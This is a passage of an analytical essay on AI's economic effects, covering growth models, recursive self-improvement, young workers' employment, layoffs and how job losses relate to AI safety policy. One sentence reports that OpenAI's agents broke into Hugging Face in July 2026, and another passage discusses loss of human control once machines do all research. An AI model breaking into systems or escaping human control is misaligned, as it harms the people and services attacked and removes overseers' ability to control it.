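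His explanation is that production is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can solve a huge set of equations instantly, but somebody must decide which equations are worth solving. As one task becomes cheap, the tasks that remain slow determine how much the economy can produce.

Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, repeats one of its illustrations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19%. The standard formula for weak links shows where a number like this comes from. If AI makes an unlimited amount of some tasks available for free, output is multiplied by

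(1 − s)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, extra supply of one input cannot make up for any shortage of another. When σ is 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one input would allow unlimited output. The table applies the formula to a case where software, which is about 2% of the American economy, becomes free, and to one where cognitive work does.

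| σ | Rise in GDP from free software | Rise in GDP from free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1,500% |

A σ of 0.2 reproduces the 19%. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for software production, which supports strong bottlenecks, though the figure for the whole economy could be different. The result is extremely sensitive to σ, especially when AI takes over a large share of the work, so a small error in estimating the gains from free software would become a very large one for free cognitive work.

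The 19% estimate also assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same. But many former office workers would look for jobs in construction, care or other work that AI could not yet do. If they were all as productive in those jobs as the people and machines already doing them, the remaining inputs would double and GDP would rise by 138%. That is too optimistic, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician and the supply of land is fixed. Still, much of the gain depends on what happens to displaced workers, so growth forecasts need to account for the labour market.

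Jones and Tonetti put weak links into a full model of the American economy. They find that most past productivity growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87% of its later TFP growth. To build this history, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks industries had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement".

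If AI continues that pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. This is impossible in a real economy, but it happens in the model because nothing stops the acceleration once machines have taken over the last slow tasks. In an earlier version with different settings, Jones and Tonetti found that faster automation would make output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060.

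People who expect rapid change are unconvinced. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, but predicts at least 30% on the grounds that automation will come sooner than they allow. At 13% growth, an economy doubles in under six years, and at 30%, in under three.

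### What explosive growth would require

The main argument for explosive growth is that AI could automate research itself. In slides titled *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) sets out the condition. Let A be the stock of useful ideas. Normally, the number of new ideas each year depends on how many researchers there are, and the supply of people grows slowly. If machines do every research task, it depends on the number of machines, K:

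new ideas per year = K × A^φ

The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Better ideas make the economy richer, and a richer economy builds more machines. If the stock of machines, K, grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, A, then dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^φ. When φ is above zero, that rate rises as ideas accumulate, so growth keeps getting faster.

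An explosion in growth requires machines to do all the research. If people still have to carry out a few essential steps, those steps limit growth and it settles down again. Laboratory experiments, clinical trials and building power stations can take time, however clever the researchers are. An explosion also requires that new discoveries don't become harder to find too quickly.

The feedback is most likely to begin in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), examines when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no increase in human researchers or computing power. In their model, this requires each one-point rise on an index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it is rising. So the feedback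 was not yet strong enough in September 2026, but they do not rule out that it soon will be.

Even if AI progress began to accelerate itself, economic growth might not accelerate too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI models more efficient, from the broad abilities that most businesses need. AI could improve very quickly at narrow tasks while changing little for hospitals and building firms. Politics and regulation could also slow its use.

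Jones thinks the gains will be large even if they come slowly. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### What more powerful AI would add

Someone deciding whether to build more powerful AI should count only the gains it would add, since people could keep using today's AI even if it were not built. Wider use of current systems may be almost enough to produce even the executives' 1.4% gain.

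How much risk the extra gain could justify depends heavily on its size. In Jones's risk model, an immediate and permanent 19% rise in consumption would justify an extinction risk of only about 1.2% if γ is 2, or 2.4% with log utility. Both are well below AI researchers' median estimate of 5%. Justifying a 5% risk on economic grounds therefore requires either much faster growth than the strong-bottleneck forecasts suggest or large improvements in health.

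Bottlenecks also affect how much income would be lost by delaying AI. If Jones is right about them, a delay of a few years loses little at first, because most of the gain would arrive decades later anyway. If growth of 30% a year is possible, a one-year delay leaves income about 23% lower in each year of the boom than it would otherwise have been. But growth that fast requires machines to take over the last human tasks in research, which is close to the loss of human control that Growiec and Prettner warn about. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker can do enormous harm by breaking just one, such as the financial system.

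The measured gains therefore support using existing AI, but the economic case for building more powerful AI depends on forecasts. The forecast gains range from less than 1% over a decade to 30% a year.

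## What AI has done to jobs by late 2026

If most firms have seen no effect from AI on their productivity, few can have replaced many workers with it. American job figures are consistent with this, with layoffs low and no sign of mass displacement. But people in their early twenties now find it harder to get work in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

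### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow full-time staff at firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people at a time. They sort occupations into five groups by how exposed they are to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. They therefore see no economy-wide displacement.

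Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs have lost them. Some of that growth may come from people who could not find work in the exposed occupations. A graduate who takes a warehouse job because nobody will hire her as a programmer widens the gap twice, since she is missing from the exposed group and adds to the other.

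Older workers in the same occupations have not fallen behind. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. This counts against explanations that should affect all ages, such as a slump in the industries that use AI most.

Firms have mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissed young staff. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year can shrink a team by nearly a fifth in two years by not replacing those who leave, and many of the people it would have hired are young. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

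### How much of the gap AI explains

The best evidence that AI is involved is that young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude users tend to hand tasks over to the model, according to Anthropic's classification of conversations. There was no similar decline in occupations where users mostly work on tasks with the model's help. The pattern weakens steadily with age, and high interest rates would not obviously produce it.

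Measures that classify chat logs may misjudge which jobs people are using AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers directly and found that these measures tend to assign conversations to generic activities common to many occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations, using data from firms with records going back to 2018. The table compares young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with that in the least exposed fifth.

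| Other differences taken into account | Gap, percentage points | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | Yes |
| Remote work | −15 | Yes |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | Weakly |
| All three | −8 | No |

Taking education into account halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, but AI may still have caused the half that education explains. If AI is best at the written, teachable knowledge that universities provide, education is part of how AI harms young workers, and 18 points is the better estimate of AI's effect. If graduates' prospects worsened for some other reason, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, 9 points is closer.

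Researchers also disagree about how far remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weak hiring. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found a link that remote work did not explain.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT alone doesn't easily explain the decline. It rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations during the pandemic, then began to fall back in 2020. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, it had returned to roughly its 2018–19 level. A correction after the pandemic boom can explain the fall up to that point, but not easily the further relative decline of 17 or 18 points.

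The result is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but disagree on education, health and public administration. Changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's weights may explain part of the difference, but the survey's unweighted gap is still only 4.7 points.

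ADP's sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, so multiplying the 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would probably overstate the national effect. In a summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices once they allow for each firm's overall hiring. They describe their findings as patterns in the data, not as proof that AI caused them.

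Other researchers' results are mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the three work, cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that linked AI exposure to rising employment across sectors up to 2024. It also cites Tucker at the Census Bureau, who found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT appeared, though some of those trends may have begun earlier. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations, but it could easily account for less than half of the 19%.

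### Why the whole labour market looks stable

In its analysis of 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

The mix of occupations is the share of all workers in each kind of job. If AI were replacing translators and bookkeepers on a large scale, their shares would shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that the lab's researchers looked for this kind of shift in an earlier edition, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and found a broadly stable labour market.

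Yale's results and the ADP results can both be true, because young workers are a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. An 11% fall in their jobs in those occupations is about 6% of the age group's employment and less than 0.6% of all employment in the sample. Even the full 21-point difference in growth would be less than 1.2% of the total. Older workers were also filling more jobs in the same occupations, which would hide the fall among young workers in the overall figures.

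Yale's method is therefore good at detecting large, general job losses but poor at detecting when beginners struggle to get hired. The ADP study is better at the latter. Yale's work is more useful for judging whether AI has put millions of people out of work, while the ADP study is more relevant to a 22-year-old with a new computing degree.

National unemployment figures also show little sign of an effect from AI, because the whole labour market has weakened. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

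The effects are still small, perhaps because AI use at work is what Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. An employer can't easily abolish a job when half the people doing it have not yet changed how they work.

### The search for a first job

Slower hiring harms job seekers, but it produces no dramatic announcements. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in those occupations take longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing jobs any faster. This conflicts with SIEPR's figures, perhaps because the two rank occupations differently. *Who Counts as Exposed?* showed how much such choices can matter.

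Economists at the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, also find that employment in exposed occupations has fallen only among the young. But they attribute this mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from university, rather than to unemployed people having trouble finding work. Many of the young people who would otherwise have been hired may therefore never have been counted as unemployed. Unemployment benefit claims are even less informative, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim.

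Job seekers have become less likely to find work. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, call AI exposure an important factor in this decline, but not the dominant one. The drop is largest among people with strong ties to the workforce in highly exposed occupations, but there are too few of them to explain the national drop. Workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half of the national decline since mid-2023.

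Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that new graduates might face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

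An average for all graduates can hide worse outcomes in particular subjects. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI at first had employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Their earnings were lower partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop because nobody will hire her as a programmer would not count as unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's figures.

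### Pay and labour's share

Employers could also respond to AI by paying people less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI for any age group. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the change in employment. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that AI can affect.

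*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, reports almost the reverse. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and finds no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, but there was no significant effect for top earners.

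A loss that large among service workers should appear in other pay data, but ADP's records show nothing like it. Edlich and Slok also measure exposure from conversations with Claude, so their results may be affected by the weakness that Bick and colleagues found in chat logs. Their study is a reason to watch wages as well as jobs, but it is not yet strong evidence that AI has cut pay.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Humlum and Vestergaard, is the best-known study from outside the United States. It links official records to surveys of about 25,000 workers in Denmark, conducted in late 2023 and 2024 and covering 11 occupations exposed to AI. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employer's encouragement, but the study found no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The official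 records make this stronger evidence than workers' own impressions. However, the surveys ended before AI agents became common, and surveys of people in work provide less evidence about people who never got hired.

American workers' pay and benefits fell to a record low of 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned from production, in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). At this level, a fall of one percentage point in workers' share cuts average pay by about 2%, enough to cancel roughly a year's productivity growth.

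The share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, though, and AI can lower it without replacing anyone. If a chipmaker's profits double because companies are building data centres, total income rises and labour's share falls, even if every worker keeps the same job at the same wage. Gross domestic income also includes the cost of equipment wearing out, which AI raises because its chips are expensive and soon obsolete. The 49.6% figure shows that workers as a group are getting a smaller part of total income, but not how much of the change comes from machines doing their work.

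### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That averages about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off around 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, so even if all the layoffs attributed to AI were in the United States, they would make up about 0.3% of the total.

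The count leaves out vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. In June 2026, Goldman used its own model, which tries to capture the wider effect, to estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. Goldman sees losses in occupations including marketing, graphic design and customer service.

The count may also include layoffs that had little to do with AI. A company that cuts staff because sales are weak, or because it hired too many people during the pandemic, has a reason to mention AI, since investors may respond better to "AI lets us do more with fewer people" than to "customers are buying less." A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI that does not yet do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April that the money for those roles was going to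 AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them.

Challenger's monthly figures suggest that these explanations are unreliable. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, a record and about 40% of that month's total. In October they blamed it for 1,265. This 97% drop is too large to reflect a change in AI's ability to replace people. A few large announcements can dominate one month, and companies may have grown warier of blaming AI as the public mood changed. For the year to date, employers most often cited market and economic conditions.

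In the same report, Goldman estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 announced layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the 319,000 is an estimate of growth beyond the construction industry's normal trend, while the count of layoffs leaves out hiring that never happened. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished. Still, the estimate shows that building AI may so far have changed employment as much as using it has.

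### Why the losses may wait for a recession

Layoffs have stayed very low. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the four-week average of new weekly claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000 in early November 2026, the lowest on record. Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" labour market to last about another year before AI has a larger effect.

In earlier waves of automation, the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs also examined 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in those occupations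 fell by an extra 4% over five years. In a recession that raised unemployment by three points, it would fall by an extra 12%.

Firms have good reasons to wait until sales fall before replacing staff with AI. While sales are growing, a manager can keep everyone busy and avoid the cost and bad feeling of dismissals, even if software could do some of the work. When sales fall, the firm has to cut costs anyway, and reorganising disrupts less business. Once it has learned to manage without the staff it dismissed, it may not rehire them when customers return.

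Another explanation for the calm is that AI changes most jobs without removing them. Arvind Narayanan expects people to spend more time checking and supervising as AI takes over the core of a task. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having people to boss around, sharing blame, or avoiding guilt. But managers may stop keeping these staff after a year of falling profits, so Hanania's point could equally explain a delay in job losses.

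The next recession will help show which of the two views is right. If Goldman is right, employment in exposed occupations should fall further than in other recessions and not recover with the rest of the economy. The first months will reveal little. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that unemployment figures and benefit claims respond to so many things that it is hard to isolate the effect of AI spreading gradually through many workplaces.

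A recession could come sooner than Goldman expects. Its economists do not forecast one in 2027, but American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One weak month does not show that a recession has begun, and payroll figures are often revised.

### How the forecasts stand

People often quote job forecasts without their dates or conditions, so a forecast can seem to have failed before its time is up.

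| Forecaster | Forecast | Period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | One to five years | Did not happen at the early end; the period runs to May 2030 |
| Larry Fink, 2026 | New graduates could face their highest unemployment in years | Summer 2026 | No significant rise |
| Goldman, August 2025 | AI could displace 6–7% of US workers, with a range of 3–14% | If firms adopt AI widely | Goldman has since raised it |
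| Goldman, October 2026 | AI could displace up to 9% of workers, about one in 11 | The transition to AI, about a decade | Too early to judge |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 6–16 million US workers may need to change occupation | By 2035 | Too early to judge |

Amodei's forecast is the boldest, and little in the current figures suggests that it is coming true. In SIEPR's data, unemployment has risen by less than one percentage point since 2022 in both the most and the least exposed occupations. His forecast for entry-level jobs has more support, because young people in exposed occupations are the group that has fallen behind. But their shortfall in the ADP data grew by only four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which would be a serious loss but still well short of the half he forecast, even if AI were responsible for all of it.

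AI is improving quickly, so a straight-line projection may underestimate what comes next. Amodei has since sounded less certain that automation will eliminate jobs, citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper can increase total demand for it. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10% of the job". That could support employment while the last 10% still needs a person, but not once AI can do that too.

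Goldman reached its figure of one in eleven by assuming that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, more than ten times the gain executives expect over the next three years. In June, Briggs said that these workers, 9% or 15 million people over a decade, would move to new positions. In October he called them displaced and added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%.

Goldman's forecast that AI will displace fifteen million people over ten years works out to an average of 125,000 a month. Goldman estimates the present effect at 11,000 jobs a month, less than a tenth of that. The comparison is rough, because the lower figure is a net loss and many displaced workers would find other jobs. Still, displacement would have to become much faster for the forecast to come true, and Goldman expects most of that acceleration when the economy turns down. Until then, both low layoffs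 and the few cuts that companies blame on AI are weak evidence about whether the forecast is right.

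## What job losses can and cannot tell a safety decision

In debates about AI safety, people may count job losses as a harm of building powerful AI, treat them as a sign of how capable AI has become, or cite them as a reason to slow down. Campaigners also hope that worry about jobs will win support for safety rules.

### What a lost job costs

When a worker loses wages, somebody else usually gains part of the money. In the translation example, $900,000 of the $1.5 million the translators lost went to the publisher and the AI company. Total lost wages therefore measure what workers have lost but overstate the loss to society.

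Workers who find another job often earn less for decades. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed American men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years at a larger firm. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years' pay over the next twenty years, with later losses discounted at 5% a year. Those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' pay. Ten to twenty years after a layoff in a recession, the men's earnings were still 15–20% lower than they would otherwise have been.

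Some of this loss is also a transfer. If the old firm paid more than other employers would for the same work, its owners or customers keep the difference once the worker has gone. But if the worker spent fifteen years learning how one insurer handles claims, that knowledge may no longer be useful to anybody, in which case the country produces less.

Damage to health is a real loss, and it may be larger than the loss of earnings. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records. Among men with long service, death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after a layoff and still 10–15% higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted, it would shorten a man's life by 1 to 1.5 years.

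If a year of life is worth $250,000, as in Jones's calculation, losing 1 to 1.5 years of life is equivalent to losing $250,000 to $375,000 per worker. By comparison, 1.4 years of average American pay is about $100,000. The health estimate is probably too high for an office worker who loses her job in a healthy economy, because it is based on long-serving men, many of whom lost their jobs in a depressed region. But a calculation that counts only earnings could still leave out most of the harm.

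### Layoffs and extinction on one scale

The following comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from Goldman's estimate that AI could displace 9% of American workers, about 15 million people, and assumes that each loses 1.4 years' pay. Americans earn about $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so the total loss is

0.09 × 1.4 × $12 trillion = $1.5 trillion

This is about $4,400 for each of 345 million residents. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of death is equivalent to a loss of $100,000 per person, so $4,400 corresponds to an extinction risk of 0.044%, or about 1 in 2,300.

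| Change to the inputs | Total cost, $ trillion | Cost per resident | Equivalent extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | $4,400 | 0.04% |
| AI displaces 3% of workers | 0.5 | $1,500 | 0.015% |
| Layoffs come when unemployment is above 8% | 3.0 | $8,800 | 0.09% |
| AI displaces 14%, with unemployment above 8% | 4.7 | $13,600 | 0.14% |
| Each displaced worker also loses a year of life | 5.3 | $15,300 | 0.15% |
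| A life is worth $14.1 million | 1.5 | $4,400 | 0.03% |
| A life is worth $750,000 | 1.5 | $4,400 | 0.6% |

AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is more than 100 times the risk in the first row. For anyone who accepts an estimate near 5%, job losses on Goldman's scale add little to the case against building powerful AI. Someone who thinks the risk is below 1 in 2,300 should count the layoffs as the larger harm.

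Powerful AI could displace far more than 9% of workers. If every American worker lost 2.8 years' pay, the cost would be about $97,000 per resident, equivalent to a 1% risk of extinction. But the 2.8-year figure only applies if displaced workers can find other jobs. If nobody ever worked for pay again, the lost wages over twenty years, discounted at 5%, would be about $455,000 per resident, equivalent to an extinction risk of about 4.6%. Most of that would be a transfer to the owners of the machines, since the machines would still produce goods and services. How much hardship this caused would depend on redistribution.

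The comparison leaves out a great deal:

- It ignores the benefits of AI, including any gains to customers and shareholders from the layoffs themselves.
- It omits lost purpose and political influence, anxiety among people who keep their jobs, and harm to displaced workers' children, who tend to do worse at school.
- It counts only American lives and jobs, and gives no weight to future generations.
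- It applies losses from mass layoffs to everyone displaced. Davis and von Wachter say that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship.
- It averages the loss over the whole population, although each displaced worker loses about $100,000 and most other people lose nothing.

### One forecast, opposite conclusions

The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026) makes Goldman's forecast sound like a warning, but it also quotes Joseph Briggs, the Goldman economist behind the forecast, as saying "History is on our side". People who stress the harm assume that displaced workers will struggle to find comparable work and that nobody will compensate them.

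Investors can treat the same displacement as evidence that AI is valuable. Goldman calculates that AI users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications to produce the profits the stock market seems to expect, according to 赵's article *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The wages of 9% of American workers come to about $1.1 trillion a year. If employers spent that money on AI instead of wages, it would roughly cover the $1 trillion.

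That would be good for AI companies, but society gains only if AI does the work at least as well for less money and displaced workers find something else useful to do. If those conditions hold and productivity rises by 15%, as Goldman assumes, the extra output would eventually be worth about $4.7 trillion a year, three times the one-off loss of $1.5 trillion in earnings. The winners could then easily compensate the displaced workers, though they might not.

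According to 赵, Goldman found that each 1% rise in productivity from new technology has historically pushed about 0.6% of workers out of their jobs. Applying that ratio to a 15% productivity gain gives the forecast that 9% of workers will be displaced, so citing the displacement as evidence of the gain is circular. The forecast is also weak evidence of lasting mass unemployment, because in the same historical data the effect on unemployment faded after about two years.

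AI companies have their own reasons to stress how much work AI could take over. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a $30 trillion market while its chief executive called for a slowdown. The two messages are compatible, since AI that could do that much human work might well be dangerous. But both depend on how capable AI will become, which a forecast of job losses does not establish.

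### Job losses as a measure of capability

If employers start replacing whole teams with AI and the work still gets done, AI has evidently become more capable. But a technology can destroy many jobs without endangering anyone's life or raising fears that it will escape human control. In Goldman's 25 disrupted occupations, which include proofreaders, meter readers and travel agents, employment fell by an average of about 25% in five years, and by nearly 60% among photo processors. Digital cameras caused much of the decline among photo processors.

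Low displacement is even weaker evidence that AI is safe. Employers adopt new tools slowly, and only 23% of American establishments use AI in any of their regular work, according to Goldman. Even a large economic change might barely affect the unemployment rate. In Goldman's historical data, a 1% productivity gain raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points when the effect peaks. If a 15% gain arrived evenly over ten years, each year's gain would add about half a point. Since each effect fades in about two years, unemployment would probably never rise by more than about one point.

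An AI system can be dangerous without thousands of employers adopting it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no employer had used the agents to replace staff. Four months later, new claims for unemployment benefit were at a record low, so anyone judging the danger by layoffs would have missed it.

Job losses in some occupations would be stronger evidence about safety than losses in others. If AI replaced most cashiers, that would reveal little about catastrophic risk, but if AI companies no longer needed human researchers, AI could probably improve itself with little human involvement. However, a company might keep its researchers for months after AI had taken over most of their work, so direct tests of what models can do give earlier warning than employment data.

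TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviewed 28 widely cited studies of AI and employment. Thirteen found that AI was causing or would cause significant displacement, thirteen found the effect on jobs unclear, and two predicted that new jobs would offset the losses. More than half of the studies that found significant displacement used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. These studies partly assume what AI can do, even though people treat them as evidence of it.

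### Different harms need different measures

People often want AI to slow down because they worry about jobs, but few measures both reduce the risk of catastrophe and do much for displaced workers.

| Measure | Effect on catastrophic risk | Effect on displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Lower if the tests detect the danger | Little |
| Waiting before using a new model for AI research | Lower if safety work catches up | May delay later job losses |
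| Pausing stronger models and giving the computing power to customers | Lower while the pause lasts | May speed up job losses |
| Unemployment insurance | None | Replaces some income |
| Retraining | None | Helps if suitable jobs exist |
| Taxing AI use | Lower only if it slows development | Helps if they receive the money |

A pause in developing stronger models would still let employers use existing ones, which most have barely begun to do. If AI companies also moved computing power from research to customers, as one of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require, AI services could become cheaper and replace workers sooner. Such a pause might still be worthwhile, but a government that chose it would need to help workers at the same time.

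Policies to make AI safe and policies to help displaced workers overlap mainly in timing. Developing powerful AI more slowly would give safety researchers longer to work and governments longer to set up insurance and taxes. It could also spread layoffs over more years, so fewer people would be looking for work at once. But help for workers is most useful in a recession, when a lost job costs about twice as much, and that may be years before or after a model's abilities become dangerous, which is when restricting it is most useful.

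Politicians have shown little interest in compensation so far. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were to encourage AI adoption, 21.8% to regulate or restrict AI, 20.6% to provide training and only 2.3% to provide compensation.

The 21.8% includes limits on workplace surveillance and taxes on robots as well as moratoria, so it does not measure support for AI safety. Radical left parties were the most likely to favour restriction. The radical right mostly joined mainstream conservatives in promoting AI, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

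### Does worry about jobs help safety rules?

Americans seem to worry about both job losses and catastrophe, although campaigners could fear that talk about jobs will distract people from catastrophe. In a September 2026 poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the same for protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half wanted it for promoting innovation. Concern about jobs is also growing. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

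Poll respondents can call everything important, so these results don't show what they would choose if they had to give something up. In an April 2026 poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, nearly 60% chose help for workers displaced by AI over incentives for technology companies to keep innovating. A poll that asked people to choose between helping workers and preventing a catastrophe would better test whether one concern crowds out the other.

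Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In their experiments with 10,800 people, reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about problems such as bias and job loss, according to the University of Zurich and the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. This makes it less plausible in general that worrying about one AI risk makes people worry less about another, but Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether news about layoffs reduces concern about catastrophe.

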